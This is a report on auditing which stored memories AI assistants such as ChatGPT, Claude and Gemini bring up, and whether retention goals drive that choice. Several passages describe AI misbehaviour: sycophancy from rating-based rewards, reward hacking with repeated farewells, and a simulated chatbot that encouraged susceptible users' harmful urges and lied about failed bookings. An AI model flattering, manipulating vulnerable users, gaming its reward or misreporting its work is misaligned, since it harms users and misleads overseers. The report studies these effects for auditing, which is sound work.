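# Auditing which stored facts an AI assistant brings up, and why

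## How a stored fact reaches a reply, and what it means to ask why

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini keep information about their users and draw on it in later conversations. The language model that writes the replies carries nothing over from one chat to the next by itself. It works from the text it receives, called its context. For an assistant to "remember" that a user is vegetarian, some part of the system has to save that information and put it back into the context later. Information kept this way is a stored fact, or a memory.

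An assistant's memory saves users from repeating themselves. It can also make them feel known, and a company has an interest in users who feel known and come back. An audit of memory use tries to establish which stored facts an assistant brings up, and whether it does so because they help with the task or because mentioning them strengthens attachment and retention. Attachment is the user's felt bond with the assistant, which researchers measure with scales of closeness or dependence. Retention is whether the user comes back within a set period.

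A user asks an assistant for a packing list for a work trip. The assistant has four stored facts about this person: "travels with hand luggage only", "has a knee injury", "recently went through a break-up" and "has a dog called Milo". The first clearly affects what goes on the list. The knee injury might too, if the user needs a brace or a bag with wheels. The other two seem irrelevant to packing, but if the assistant said it hoped the trip would be a good distraction after a hard month, or asked who is looking after Milo, the reply could well feel warmer than a bare list.

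### From conversation to store to reply

A fact first has to get into the store. Sometimes the user asks for this outright ("remember that I only take hand luggage"). More often the software extracts the fact from something the user said for another purpose. Our traveller may have asked for exercises that spare a bad knee without thinking that anything in the question would be stored.

The system then stores the fact either as a separate item or as part of a summary that a model rewrites from time to time. The difference matters to an auditor because someone can delete or edit a separate item without changing the others. A summary may mention the dog only in half a sentence about long walks, and the next rewrite may omit the knee altogether. Summarizing therefore selects among the facts before anyone asks for a packing list.

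Retrieval is the step that selects stored facts and places them in the text the model reads before it replies. Some designs do almost no selection and include the whole summary every time. Others run a search and include only the results. Each appearance of a fact in that text is an exposure.

After an exposure, one of three things can happen. In surfacing, the model mentions the fact so that the user sees that the assistant remembered it ("since you only take hand luggage..."). In silent influence, the model lets the fact change the reply without mentioning it, for instance by leaving large bottles off the list. Silent influence can begin before the model writes the reply. According to OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may use remembered details such as location or diet to phrase a web search. The third possibility is that the fact makes no difference.

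Over-personalization means using stored facts, openly or silently, where the request does not call for them. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) reports a small, clear case in which the software developer Simon Willison uploaded a photo of his dog and asked ChatGPT to dress it in a pelican costume. ChatGPT did, but it also added a sign he had not asked for, reading "Half Moon Bay", a place he had mentioned in an earlier chat.

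For a fact already in the store, the chance that a reply mentions it is a product of two chances:

P(mentioned) = P(retrieved) × P(mentioned, given that it was retrieved)

This assumes that the user has not brought the fact up again in the current chat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the break-up appears in 5 packing lists out of 100. One assistant might retrieve it for all 100 lists but mention it in only 5, while another might retrieve it for only 5 and mention it in each. The user can't see the difference, but the first assistant also had the break-up in its context when it wrote the other 95 lists, so the break-up may have influenced them without being mentioned. A repair would also target a different part of each system.

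### Summaries in every chat, and searches on demand

ChatGPT has the best-documented memory of the three assistants, and OpenAI has rebuilt it twice. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) announced the feature in February, and the company dates the launch to April. Willison got ChatGPT to print its instructions for the first version and found a tool named "bio", which the model could call by writing a message addressed to it. Whatever the model wrote there appeared in the context of future conversations, under the heading "model set context". Users could read the list of saved memories and delete entries one at a time. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company's history of these designs, describes two weaknesses of this version: it wrote things down mostly on strong cues, such as the word "remember", and its entries went stale.

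The second version arrived on 10 April 2025. Willison (2025), in *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*, quotes the announcement that memory could now reference all of a user's past chats. This version relied on a background process that OpenAI calls dreaming, which reads the chat history and writes a summary of the user without being asked to remember anything. The system added details from this material to the start of every conversation. Users soon learned how to make ChatGPT reproduce the text, and Schneier (2025), in *What LLMs Know About Their Users*, gives a prompt that lists its headings: "Assistant Response Preferences", "Notable Past Conversation Topic Highlights", "Helpful User Insights" and "User Interaction Metadata". Under this design, if the summary includes the break-up, it is in the model's context even when the user wants a packing list, a regular expression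 or a soup recipe.

The third version came out in early June 2026. *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that it went first to paying users in the United States, with free users due to follow within weeks. Dreaming had previously supplemented the saved list, but OpenAI now considers it good enough to replace the list. The process also updates facts as time passes, so "You're going to Singapore in July" later becomes a past trip. Users can correct a memory summary and use it to say which topics ChatGPT should bring up and when. An auditor therefore has to rule out another cause, because a fact may appear or be left out at the user's request.

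The editable summary shows only part of what ChatGPT stores. According to OpenAI's help page, it may omit details that are less relevant, "unsuitable for the summary", or drawn from sources that ChatGPT does not display individually. An early memory feature in Microsoft's Bing also hid information from users. Willison quotes Mikhail Parakhin, who says the team first planned to show people their profiles but "had to hide it" because they took offence at entries like "Has narcissistic tendencies". ChatGPT's option "Don't mention this again" reduces future references to a fact but does not remove its source, so an auditor cannot assume that a fact has no effect just because it no longer appears in replies.

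OpenAI now says that ChatGPT searches a user's history only when the context is likely to improve the answer. It can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, and a Sources display under some replies lists part of what it used. Some users can switch back to the older list of saved memories. Two people who both use ChatGPT with memory may therefore be using quite different systems, so an audit has to record which one each person has.

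By contrast, the Claude that Willison described in September 2025 began each conversation with no profile of the user. It had two tools, one to search past chats by topic and one to fetch recent ones. For the packing list, such a model might search for "travel" and find the chat about hand luggage. The break-up would stay out of the context unless it came up in a chat the search returned, such as one about a cancelled holiday. That can easily happen, because this kind of search returns stretches of old conversation with whatever else is in them. Still, each use of a tool showed up in the conversation, so an observer could see that a search took place, and when.

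Anthropic later added a summary of the user's chats, refreshed every 24 hours and supplied to every new conversation outside a project. A small number of organizations still have this summary, but Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* announced its replacement in 2026. Claude now writes short topic files during the chat, and users can open, edit or delete each one. Paying users still have the search tools. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, the help page as of November 2026, says that searches appear as tool calls, with citations that link back to the original chats. The page explains in much more detail how Claude saves topics than how saved topics get into a particular conversation.

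By default, Claude does not store sensitive subjects, which Anthropic says include health, religion and politics. It does store "the people and places in your work and life". If a user keeps the defaults, the store might contain Milo and possibly the break-up, but not the knee injury, which is the most likely of the three to matter for packing. A privacy filter can thus change which facts the assistant has to choose from, and an auditor who looks only at replies would mistake the missing injury for a retrieval failure.

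Gemini mixes the two approaches on a larger scale, since it can draw on a person's Gmail, photos, searches and YouTube history as well as past chats. In Google's paper on the system, *Building Personal Intelligence*, Venkatachary (2026) explains that this material often exceeds a context of a million tokens (the word fragments that models read) by orders of magnitude. The system therefore separates general questions from personal ones, runs searches for the personal ones, and condenses the results into the context, a technique Google calls "context packing". Gemini's criterion, according to Google's *Personal Intelligence*, is whether the user's instructions, past chats or app data "could be helpful in formulating an answer".

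Venkatachary acknowledges several ways this goes wrong. A user who likes coffee shops asks for a trip to Australia and gets an itinerary of coffee shops. Someone with a marathon coming up asks what socks to buy and hears only about running socks. Gemini may suggest an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has since left. A retrieval step that overrates a prominent fact or misses a later one would produce all of these mistakes, without any motive to build attachment. Auditors looking for emotional manipulation need to be able to distinguish it from such retrieval errors.

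Gemini has also had an editable memory summary since November 2026. The summary is sorted into background, relationships, work, interests and preferences, and includes a history of changes. It is officially for adult subscribers in the United States, but *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that it worked on a free account abroad.

The old distinction between inserting a summary and searching on demand now describes parts of systems better than whole products, but it still helps show where stored facts are chosen. When a summary goes into every chat, the system chooses facts as it writes the summary, and the model chooses among them again as it writes the reply. When the model searches, much of the choice is made when it decides to search and words the query, and a log can capture both steps.

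### What gets stored

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on what a real store contains. The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds on them. Eighty ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, used this right to obtain their histories and donated them to research. The team searched the histories for calls to the "bio" tool and found 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the 80 users.

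The main result is that ChatGPT created 96% of the entries without a detected request from the user. A keyword search for phrases such as "remember", "note that" and "add to memory" detected 84 requests. It will have missed requests worded differently. If it used only the English terms that the paper lists, it will also have missed some from the 30 users who wrote mainly in other languages. Even after a generous correction, ChatGPT would have initiated most of the entries.

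The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o classify each entry using the legal definitions. It labelled 28% of entries as containing personal data as the GDPR defines it, and 7% as containing data in the law's specially protected categories, most often health. OpenAI's stated policy at the time was that ChatGPT should not proactively store sensitive information. The percentages are rough. When two of the researchers labelled 100 entries by hand, they agreed with each other 88% of the time and with the model 74% of the time.

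The labels are more reliable (93% agreement with the model) for another figure, that 52% of entries held psychological insights about the user, but this category is less intimate than it sounds. An entry counted if it referred to any mental state, and 73% of the entries that counted referred to a desire, which includes plain preferences. "Travels with hand luggage only" could qualify. Emotions appeared in 14% of the psychological entries, or about 7% of all entries. These are closest to the break-up in the example, and some are very personal, such as one recording that the user has felt lonely despite having friends and family and is seeking more companionship.

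Most entries were faithful to their source. GPT-4o, this time as judge, rated 77% as stated directly by the user or paraphrased from the user's words, and another 14% as logical inferences. A few went beyond the evidence. For example, when one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana.

Dash and colleagues studied saved memories, the explicit list, and not the summaries that dreaming produces. Their data also cover only what was stored. They show that an assistant may have a user's loneliness on file, but not how often or when the assistant brings it up.

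### Three meanings of "why"

Suppose the assistant mentions Milo in the packing list. Asking why can mean at least three things, and each requires different evidence.

Asking why can mean asking what the designers intended the memory system to do. The evidence consists of public statements, design documents, the written instructions that the model receives and, if an auditor can get them, internal discussions. All three companies publicly give usefulness as the aim. OpenAI writes of letting conversations start "from shared context rather than from scratch". An auditor can check a system against such statements, as Dash and colleagues did with the policy on sensitive information. But the statements are weak evidence that a company had no other aim, because a company that also hoped for more frequent visits would have little reason to mention it on a help page.

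Someone who asks why an assistant mentioned a fact may also want to know what training or product testing rewarded. In reinforcement learning, developers have the model write replies, score them, and adjust the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. In an A/B test, they give two versions of a product to different groups of users and compare the results. If users tend to approve of replies that mention their dogs, either procedure can produce an assistant that mentions dogs, even though nobody planned it. The evidence for this kind of explanation is the reward definition, the measurements used to choose which version shipped, and the model's behaviour before and after a change.

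OpenAI has described one case in which rewards led a model to behave in ways its designers did not want. On 25 April 2025 it released an update that made ChatGPT markedly sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter users and agree with them, and it withdrew the update within days. The company's post-mortem, which Willison quotes at length, lists a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one suspected cause. The A/B tests had looked good, and OpenAI launched the update even though some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. The update also included changes to memory, and OpenAI reported that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. The episode concerns flattery rather than the choice of stored facts, but it gives reason to ask whether approval ratings could shape that choice in the same way.

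In the remaining sense, "why" is a statistical question about which features of a fact predict that the assistant will select it. Candidates include how closely the fact matches the request, how recent it is, how often the user has talked about it and how emotional it is. The evidence is a large number of replies to known requests from accounts whose stored facts are known. An outsider can collect this without the company's help, at least for surfacing. The replies might show, for instance, that emotional facts turn up more often than neutral ones that are equally useful to the task. Such a pattern would be worth knowing, but it could have several causes. Training may have rewarded warmth, the designers may have wanted the assistant to show tact, or people may talk about a break-up in more chats than they talk about luggage, so that it takes up more of the summary.

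Users can take a shortcut and ask the assistant. When Willison asked about the sign in the picture, ChatGPT answered, "Because you've mentioned being in Half Moon Bay before." This is a plausible account of where the fact came from, but it doesn't explain why that fact ended up in the picture when many others did not, and it doesn't bear on any of the three questions. A model composes an explanation of its earlier output the same way it composes any other text, and nothing guarantees that the explanation matches the process that produced the output.

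Some of the four facts in the example are more informative about motive than others. An assistant built purely for usefulness would mention the hand luggage, and one built purely to bring people back very likely would too, since people return to a tool that gets their packing right. An auditor can therefore learn almost nothing from mentions of the luggage about which kind of assistant they are auditing. The break-up and the dog are more informative because the two assistants should handle them differently.

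## How retention goals could influence which facts are brought up

No public evidence shows that a deployed assistant chooses which memories to mention to bring users back. A retention goal could still affect the choice, even if nobody intended it to, through the reactions that developers train on, the tests they use to choose between versions, the score that ranks stored facts, or the written instructions that the model reads. All four practices exist, and each would leave a different trace for an auditor. But an assistant might also bring up a user's break-up in a packing list for ordinary reasons, some of which would leave much the same trace.

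### Training on users' reactions

Training a chatbot directly on whether users come back is difficult because the result comes days later and depends on much besides any one reply. Pinterest now trains its home feed on rewards tied to retention, according to *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), but immediate reactions are easier to work with. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe how they chose one for Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, partly because of its link to retention.

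The team counted a user as retained if the person was active between days 8 and 14 after first using the chatbot. They then ran a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an outcome change with other quantities, on users' first-day feedback, with controls that included how many prompts each person sent. A rise of ten percentage points in a user's ratio of heart reactions was associated with 8% higher odds of retention. The same rise was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. If 20% of users would otherwise stay, 8% higher odds would raise that to about 21%. The team chose the heart, which it calls a Love reaction, because of this correlation and because hearts are plentiful enough and easy to interpret. The correlation does not show that replies which earn hearts make people return, since someone who likes the chatbot on the first day may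 both give more hearts and come back more.

The team next built a reward model, a program that scores replies during training. They trained a small language model, which they called P[Love], to estimate the probability that a user would give a reply a heart. The training data was a million examples from real traffic, each with up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the reply and a label for whether the user gave it a heart. Users gave hearts to about 0.1% of messages, so the team oversampled messages with hearts until they made up 10% of the data. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, P[Love]'s average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in heart reactions in live tests.

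Finally, they trained three versions of a larger model that differed only in how much weight P[Love] had relative to the helpfulness and safety scores. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the moderate weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and the heavy weight raised it by 28%, from 1,000 hearts per million prompts to roughly 1,280. The biggest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The heavily weighted version also scored about 16% lower on helpfulness. The paper reports no effect on retention.

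The training also produced reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the developers wanted. Users often give a heart as they leave, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The share of replies with "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the heavily weighted version, which sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was still typing. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Meta had chosen hearts because they were linked to retention, but the resulting chatbot tended to end conversations. Some companion apps instead press users to stay when they say goodbye.

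P[Love] took the conversation as input, but not the user's stored facts. It could reward a mention of Milo for its warmth, but could not be used to check whether the store contained a dog. Han and colleagues also found it poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones. If replies that named a pet had received more hearts, this training would have made such mentions more common whether or not they helped with the task. The training also favoured farewells, so the packing list might end with "Have a great trip, and give Milo a hug!" rather than a question about who is looking after him.

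Such training mainly changes how likely the model is to mention a fact it has already retrieved. It can also change retrieval if the model words its own searches or writes its own memory entries. An auditor inside the company could give the versions from before and after training the same request and the same four facts, then count how often each version mentions each fact. Meta's three versions would have suited this test well, but the paper doesn't include such a count.

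Averages can also hide an effect confined to a few users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small language models on feedback from simulated users. In one setting, the users told a chatbot therapist about urges such as taking drugs or stealing. Most rewarded sound advice, but some, whom the researchers called "gameable", gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged their urges. The chatbot could read a short description of each user's character. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, it learned to encourage their urges while treating everyone else properly. It did so even when the descriptions did not call the gameable users gullible.

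Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data had mixed results. In a ticket-booking task, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead.

Williams and colleagues name ChatGPT's memory as one way a real model could come to behave harmfully only towards users with a particular profile. A stored fact such as the break-up could have the same effect as the character description. It would then influence the reply without being mentioned, and an auditor would miss this if all the test accounts had cheerful histories. But the experiment involved no memory system and no real users, and the training changed the chatbot's advice rather than which facts it mentioned.

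Since then companies have trained on the reactions of real users. Meta used hearts, and OpenAI used the thumbs-up data behind its sycophantic update of April 2025. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of models for Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, all optimized for engagement. The team tried to predict several user reactions but found the data noisy. They ended up using two, a thumbs-up and whether the user wrote again within ten minutes, and only to select training examples. The main reward came from trained annotators who ranked replies by how engaging they were. This method is milder than the one Williams and colleagues simulated, and so far only simulations have shown models targeting susceptible users.

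### Choosing versions by return rates

A company can select for return visits without training on them, by releasing whichever version brings the most users back in its A/B tests. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, describe how this worked for the April 2025 update, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. By then the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI. Engineers built many candidates and A/B tested a handful. Four employees said that users in these tests preferred the responses of a version known as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI released HH despite its testers' doubts.

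According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), such tests look at usage patterns as well as ratings and side-by-side preferences. The update combined changes to memory with changes to the use of feedback and the freshness of its data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own.

When a company tests several changes together, it is hard to tell which one caused the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that version A mentions the break-up in 5% of packing lists and version B in 10%, and that B is also better at arithmetic. If 61% of B's users return the next day against 60% of A's, the company ships B, including the extra mentions. It can't tell from comparing whole versions whether those mentions helped, made no difference or even put some people off. Over many releases, though, the company would tend to keep changes to memory that do bring people back.

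Nie and colleagues ran seven-day A/B tests on eight releases of Meta's AI characters after the public launch, and seven of the releases raised engagement. The largest gain was 8.8%, measured on the average share of periods in the week in which a user was active, which is close to a return rate.

If retention goals influenced which facts the assistant brings up, the evidence would be in the company's experiment records, which would show what the company measured and why it released the winning version. An outsider could see only that the assistant started mentioning a user's break-up much more often on the date of a release, and any of the changes in that release might explain the increase.

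An OpenAI spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company tracks whether users come back because return visits show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. This is partly right, since people do return to tools that work, but HH also did well on that measure. After withdrawing HH, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction when it uses feedback. Whether this helps depends on how the company measures satisfaction. Asking people weeks later whether the assistant served them well would give the company new information, but counting who still uses it would be another measure of retention.

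### Retrieval scores that favour emotional facts

A retention goal could also act before the model sees any facts, through the score that ranks them. Most retrieval systems rank by similarity. Software converts the request and each stored fact into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists, and then compares the lists. Some designs add terms for how recent a fact is and how much emotion came with it. Aschenbrenner, Heisler and colleagues (2026), in *Not Forgotten*, give a complete formula of this kind for Kim, a humanoid robot head that holds conversations. In words, it is:

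score = 50 × similarity + strength

strength = (3 × newness + 2 × ln(1 + times retrieved) + 1.5 × recency of use) × (1 + 0.5 × emotional intensity)

Newness is 1 when the system stores the fact and falls by 0.1 a day, reaching zero after ten days. Recency of use returns to 1 whenever the system retrieves the fact and falls by 0.05 a day. For emotional intensity, a language model rates the user's valence (negative to positive) and arousal (calm or tired to excited or angry) at the time of storage, each from −1 to 1. Intensity is √(valence² + arousal²), so strong feelings raise it whether they are pleasant or not. If the model rates the traveller's sadness about the break-up at −0.8 for valence and −0.6 for arousal, the intensity is 1, and the strength of the memory goes up by half.

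Here is the formula applied to the four facts when the user asks for a packing list. All the inputs are invented.

| Stored fact | Similarity | Days since stored | Days since last retrieved | Times retrieved | Emotional intensity | Score without emotion | Score with emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand luggage only | 0.50 | 30 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 27.2 | 27.2 |
| Knee injury | 0.40 | 15 | 12 | 1 | 0.4 | 22.0 | 22.4 |
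| Break-up | 0.38 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1.0 | 25.8 | 29.2 |
| Dog called Milo | 0.30 | 60 | 2 | 7 | 0.6 | 20.5 | 22.2 |

The emotional term moves the break-up ahead of the hand luggage, which would otherwise come first. If the system had room for only one fact, it would give the model the fact about the break-up, and the model would write the list without the one about the luggage.

Kim's designers gave similarity a high weight so that the other terms would only break near-ties. The break-up's strength is about 8 points higher than the luggage's, so the luggage ranks first only if its similarity is higher by more than 0.16, which might well happen in a real search. But a developer could lower the weight from 50 to 10, and then the break-up would win unless the luggage's similarity was higher by more than 0.80. Each retrieval also raises a fact's count and renews its recency, so a fact that emotion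 once lifted to the top is more likely to be retrieved for the next request, whatever its topic.

Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ZifaMem*, describe a memory system for AI companions that gives similarity much less weight:

score = 0.35 × similarity + 0.30 × strength + 0.35 × importance

Emotion affects a memory's score through the strength term, and the system also promotes any session with an emotional peak to longer-term memory. If all three terms run from 0 to 1, a memory of a break-up with a similarity of 0.10 and 0.8 for both strength and importance scores 0.555. A memory about hand luggage with a similarity of 0.50, a strength of 0.2 and an importance of 0.4 scores 0.375. The formula comes from a research system, which the paper distinguishes from the company's deployed service.

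Neither team gives retention as its reason. Aschenbrenner and colleagues expected emotional weighting to make recall more natural, but their user study hardly tested this because it relied on facts such as a favourite comfort food. Yet a company could arrive at the same weights by trying several and keeping those with the best return rate. An auditor could find the weights in the code and use a log of each term to see when emotion decided the ranking, but would need the experiment records to learn why the weights had those values. An outside auditor could check whether emotional facts appear in replies more often than neutral facts that match the request equally well.

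### Instructions to act as a friend

Developers also influence how a model uses memories through the instructions it reads before a conversation. Kim's instructions describe an ironic, friendly android and tell it to "use memories naturally" without forcing in everything at once. An instruction to talk like a close friend could well lead the model to mention the break-up, since a close friend might. The instruction would be worded the same way whether the developer wanted to comfort users or keep them using the product.

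Meta's Project Omni is the closest public evidence of a company aiming to retain users by having chatbots follow up on remembered conversations. In July 2025 Business Insider reported on guidelines from Alignerr, a data-labelling firm helping to train the customizable chatbots in Meta's AI Studio. According to Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages*, the chatbots would send follow-up messages based on earlier conversations. The aims stated in the guidelines were to provide value for users and "help to improve re-engagement and user retention". In one example, a film chatbot asks whether the user has discovered any new soundtracks.

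According to The Decoder, Meta allowed a chatbot to message only users who had sent it at least five messages within 14 days, and the chatbot would not write again if the user ignored its first message. It was also to avoid sensitive topics unless the user had mentioned them, so it could still bring up a break-up the user had told it about. The guidelines present retention as the aim of the messages as a whole, not of the choice of details in them. Meta was still testing the feature, which involved characters that start conversations rather than an assistant answering a request.

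Instructions are the easiest of these influences to check. Users have repeatedly got models to reproduce them, and a developer can delete a sentence from the instructions, keep the model and stored facts the same, and see whether the assistant mentions the break-up less often.

### Ordinary reasons for the same behaviour

Many retrievers, including Kim's, return a fixed number of facts however badly the facts match. If the number is three and the store holds only our traveller's four facts, then the break-up, the dog, or both will be in the context for every request, even one for a packing list or a soup recipe. Over-retrieval is common enough that researchers have built benchmarks for it. Requiring a minimum match score would prevent much of it. Stanford HAI's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026) recommends "minimum necessary context", in which a separate component passes on only what a defined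 task requires, and this would also prevent much of it. Returning a fixed number of facts does not in itself favour emotional facts over others, such as a preference for metric units.

Models can also overuse whatever they are given. In training, the text in the context is often there because the answer depends on it, so a model may learn to use any fact it finds there. In a related problem, Nie and colleagues' chatbots picked up undesirable patterns from their prompts and overused phrases such as "OMG" and "mind blown". Cleaning up the training examples and prompts cut repetitive phrases by 60% in live traffic. That finding concerns style, but a summary that puts the break-up at the start of every conversation could similarly lead the model to mention it too often. If so, the model would mention a dull fact in the same position about as often.

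Designers may want warmth because they think it is good for users. Someone going through a break-up may appreciate a kind word, or a packing list that doesn't suggest borrowing a bag from their partner. Fang and colleagues argue that a companion chatbot fails its user when it forgets the grief they shared last week. In their tests, a language model judge rated replies 11.4% higher for emotional intelligence when the chatbots had structured memory than when they had the full raw transcript. A team with this aim would have good reason to give emotional facts more weight, even if it never looked at how often users return.

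Warmth for the user's sake is the hardest of these explanations to distinguish from a retention goal, because both can lead to the same formula, instructions and replies. They lead to different choices when the aims conflict, for instance if mentioning the break-up brings back users who later say they wish the assistant hadn't raised it. A company's choice in such a case is better evidence of its motives than the assistant's warmth. OpenAI's record is mixed. It withdrew HH quickly once users complained. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the version it restored was also too sycophantic, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept it because going back further would have meant losing gains in maths, science and coding.

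## Whether being remembered makes users more attached

A company has little to gain from mentioning a user's break-up, and an auditor has little reason to look for it, unless the mention makes the user more attached. Two large randomized trials have compared chatbots with and without memory, and in both, memory had little or no effect on how close people felt to the chatbot. A warm manner had a much larger effect. However, neither trial tested exactly what an auditor looks for, which is open mention of personal facts that the task doesn't need.

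### What the scales and return rates measure

The Inclusion of Other in the Self scale, a common measure of closeness, shows seven pairs of circles that overlap to different degrees. The person picks the pair that best depicts their relationship with the chatbot. This takes seconds, so researchers can repeat it every day.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) used this scale and also had people rate statements from 0 to 100 each week. One statement, "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", measured separation distress. Others covered feeling understood, being comfortable sharing personal thoughts, and wishing to talk to the AI about problems between sessions. This last wish comes closer to dependence, since a person can feel close to something without needing it.

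*How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) also treats attachment and psychological dependence as separate outcomes, and there is some evidence that attachment can increase without dependence. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, summarize a five-week study by Chandra and colleagues in which people who had regular social and emotional conversations with a chatbot became more attached to it but not more dependent on it.

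Kirk and colleagues also wanted a measure that didn't rely on self-report, so at the end of the month they let participants choose whether to say goodbye to their chatbot, which took extra time. The 44% who did had reported much more separation distress than the rest (65.6 against 35.9). The measure is rough, because some people say goodbye out of politeness, and the coldest version of the chatbot also drew many goodbyes.

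Kirk and colleagues distinguish liking a chatbot from wanting more of it, and 23% of their participants came to want it more while liking it less. A company that tracked only satisfaction would see these users' scores fall and might miss their growing attachment.

Researchers can measure retention in a deployed product by checking the logs for users who came back. Retention is harder to study in experiments, because participants are paid to return. Researchers usually ask participants whether they intend to return instead, or follow up with them after the payments stop.

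In *How AI Companionship Develops*, participants' feelings about their own AI companions strongly predicted how they felt about a generic chatbot that the researchers supplied. Random assignment spreads people with different prior feelings evenly across groups. A company that compared users who keep memory on with users who switch it off couldn't assume that its groups were balanced in this way.

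### Five days of relationship advice

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, is the most direct test so far. In it, 992 people completed five daily conversations of 15 to 20 minutes with a chatbot. The topics all concerned relationships, such as setting boundaries or planning a difficult conversation. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots. The control chatbot started afresh every day, the memory chatbot received a running summary of the person's earlier conversations, and the survey chatbot received a profile based on a questionnaire from before the study.

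Closeness, measured with the circles, rose by about 0.15 of a point per session in every group, or 0.6 of a point over the five days. Averaged over the sessions, it was 4.18 with memory and 4.16 without, a difference of 0.03 standard deviations (d = 0.03). Researchers conventionally call a difference of 0.2 small. Closeness also did not grow significantly faster with memory.

The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.23 to +0.28 points for this difference. The trial therefore makes a large average effect very unlikely, but it can't exclude one nearly half the size of the growth everybody showed. The average also includes the first session, when the memory chatbot had nothing to remember.

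Participants noticed the memory and felt more known, rating the memory chatbot as considerably more personalized than the control (d = 0.67), but they did not feel closer to it. Memory also did not change how friendly, useful, competent or creepy they found the chatbot, or how much they regretted sharing information. After the study, the memory group was slightly less likely than the control group to find it acceptable to seek emotional care from AI (d = −0.16), the opposite of what one would expect if memory fostered attachment.

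Two behavioural results suggest the opposite. A language model counted the pieces of personal information in each person's messages, and the count rose faster over the five days in the memory group. If this holds up, memory could lead users to reveal more, which would give the assistant more to store. But the average difference was small (3.34 against 3.04) and just missed statistical significance after correction.

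The other result comes from a task in which people listed uses for a paperclip with suggestions from an AI. Ten of the suggestions were impossible, such as extending a wifi signal, and accepting them counted as over-reliance. Memory did not affect how many of these people accepted, but the memory group accepted, on average, about half a suggestion more from the ten plausible ones. Both this result and the faster rise in disclosure come from exploratory analyses that did not correct for the number of outcomes tested, so they need to be confirmed in another study before they can be relied on.

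In the first session, people in both personalized groups were less willing to act on the chatbot's advice than people in the control group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot may feel presumptuous when it already seems to know things about someone. That could explain the result for the survey chatbot, but the memory chatbot had no information about users yet. A likelier cause for that group, which the researchers note, is that both personalized chatbots had extra instructions about how to tailor their replies. Comparing the memory and control groups therefore partly measures the effect of those instructions.

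Those instructions matter even more for interpreting the null result. They required the model to use only relevant details, personalize subtly, and not reveal that it had a summary. For example, it was to recommend the library as a quiet place to study without mentioning that the user likes quiet places. The trial therefore mostly tested what this report calls silent influence by relevant facts, not open mentions of irrelevant ones, such as condolences about a break-up in reply to a request for a packing list.

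### A month with warmer and colder chatbots

Kirk and colleagues ran a longer trial with 2,028 adults in the UK, who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. About half got a chatbot that was given summaries of their previous conversations and told to use them. The researchers separately varied how much the chatbot sought a relationship with the user. They added a set of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity, which made its replies warmer or colder without changing its written instructions.

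Participants clearly noticed the chatbot's memory. When asked whether the AI seemed to remember earlier conversations, they gave an average rating of 83.6 out of 100 with memory and 33.0 without. But memory did not change how likeable, engaging or helpful they found the chatbot, and it had mostly null effects on the other outcomes. It did move people about 3 points on a 0 to 100 scale towards seeing the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool.

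Warmth moved them by more than 14 points on the same scale. Compared with the colder versions, the warmer ones also raised separation distress by 6 points, the feeling of being understood by 10, and the intention to seek AI companionship in future by nearly 6. The effects peaked at moderate warmth and weakened at the strongest setting. This fits an older finding from Bickmore and Picard's month-long study. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) recounts that an agent designed to build a relationship with its users could, through that behaviour, affect their liking, trust and willingness to continue.

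People also mistook a chatbot's warmth for memory. Among participants whose chatbot had no memory, those with a warm version rated it 13 points more personalized than those with a cold one. Auditors therefore can't measure how much an assistant uses its memory by asking users how well it seems to know them.

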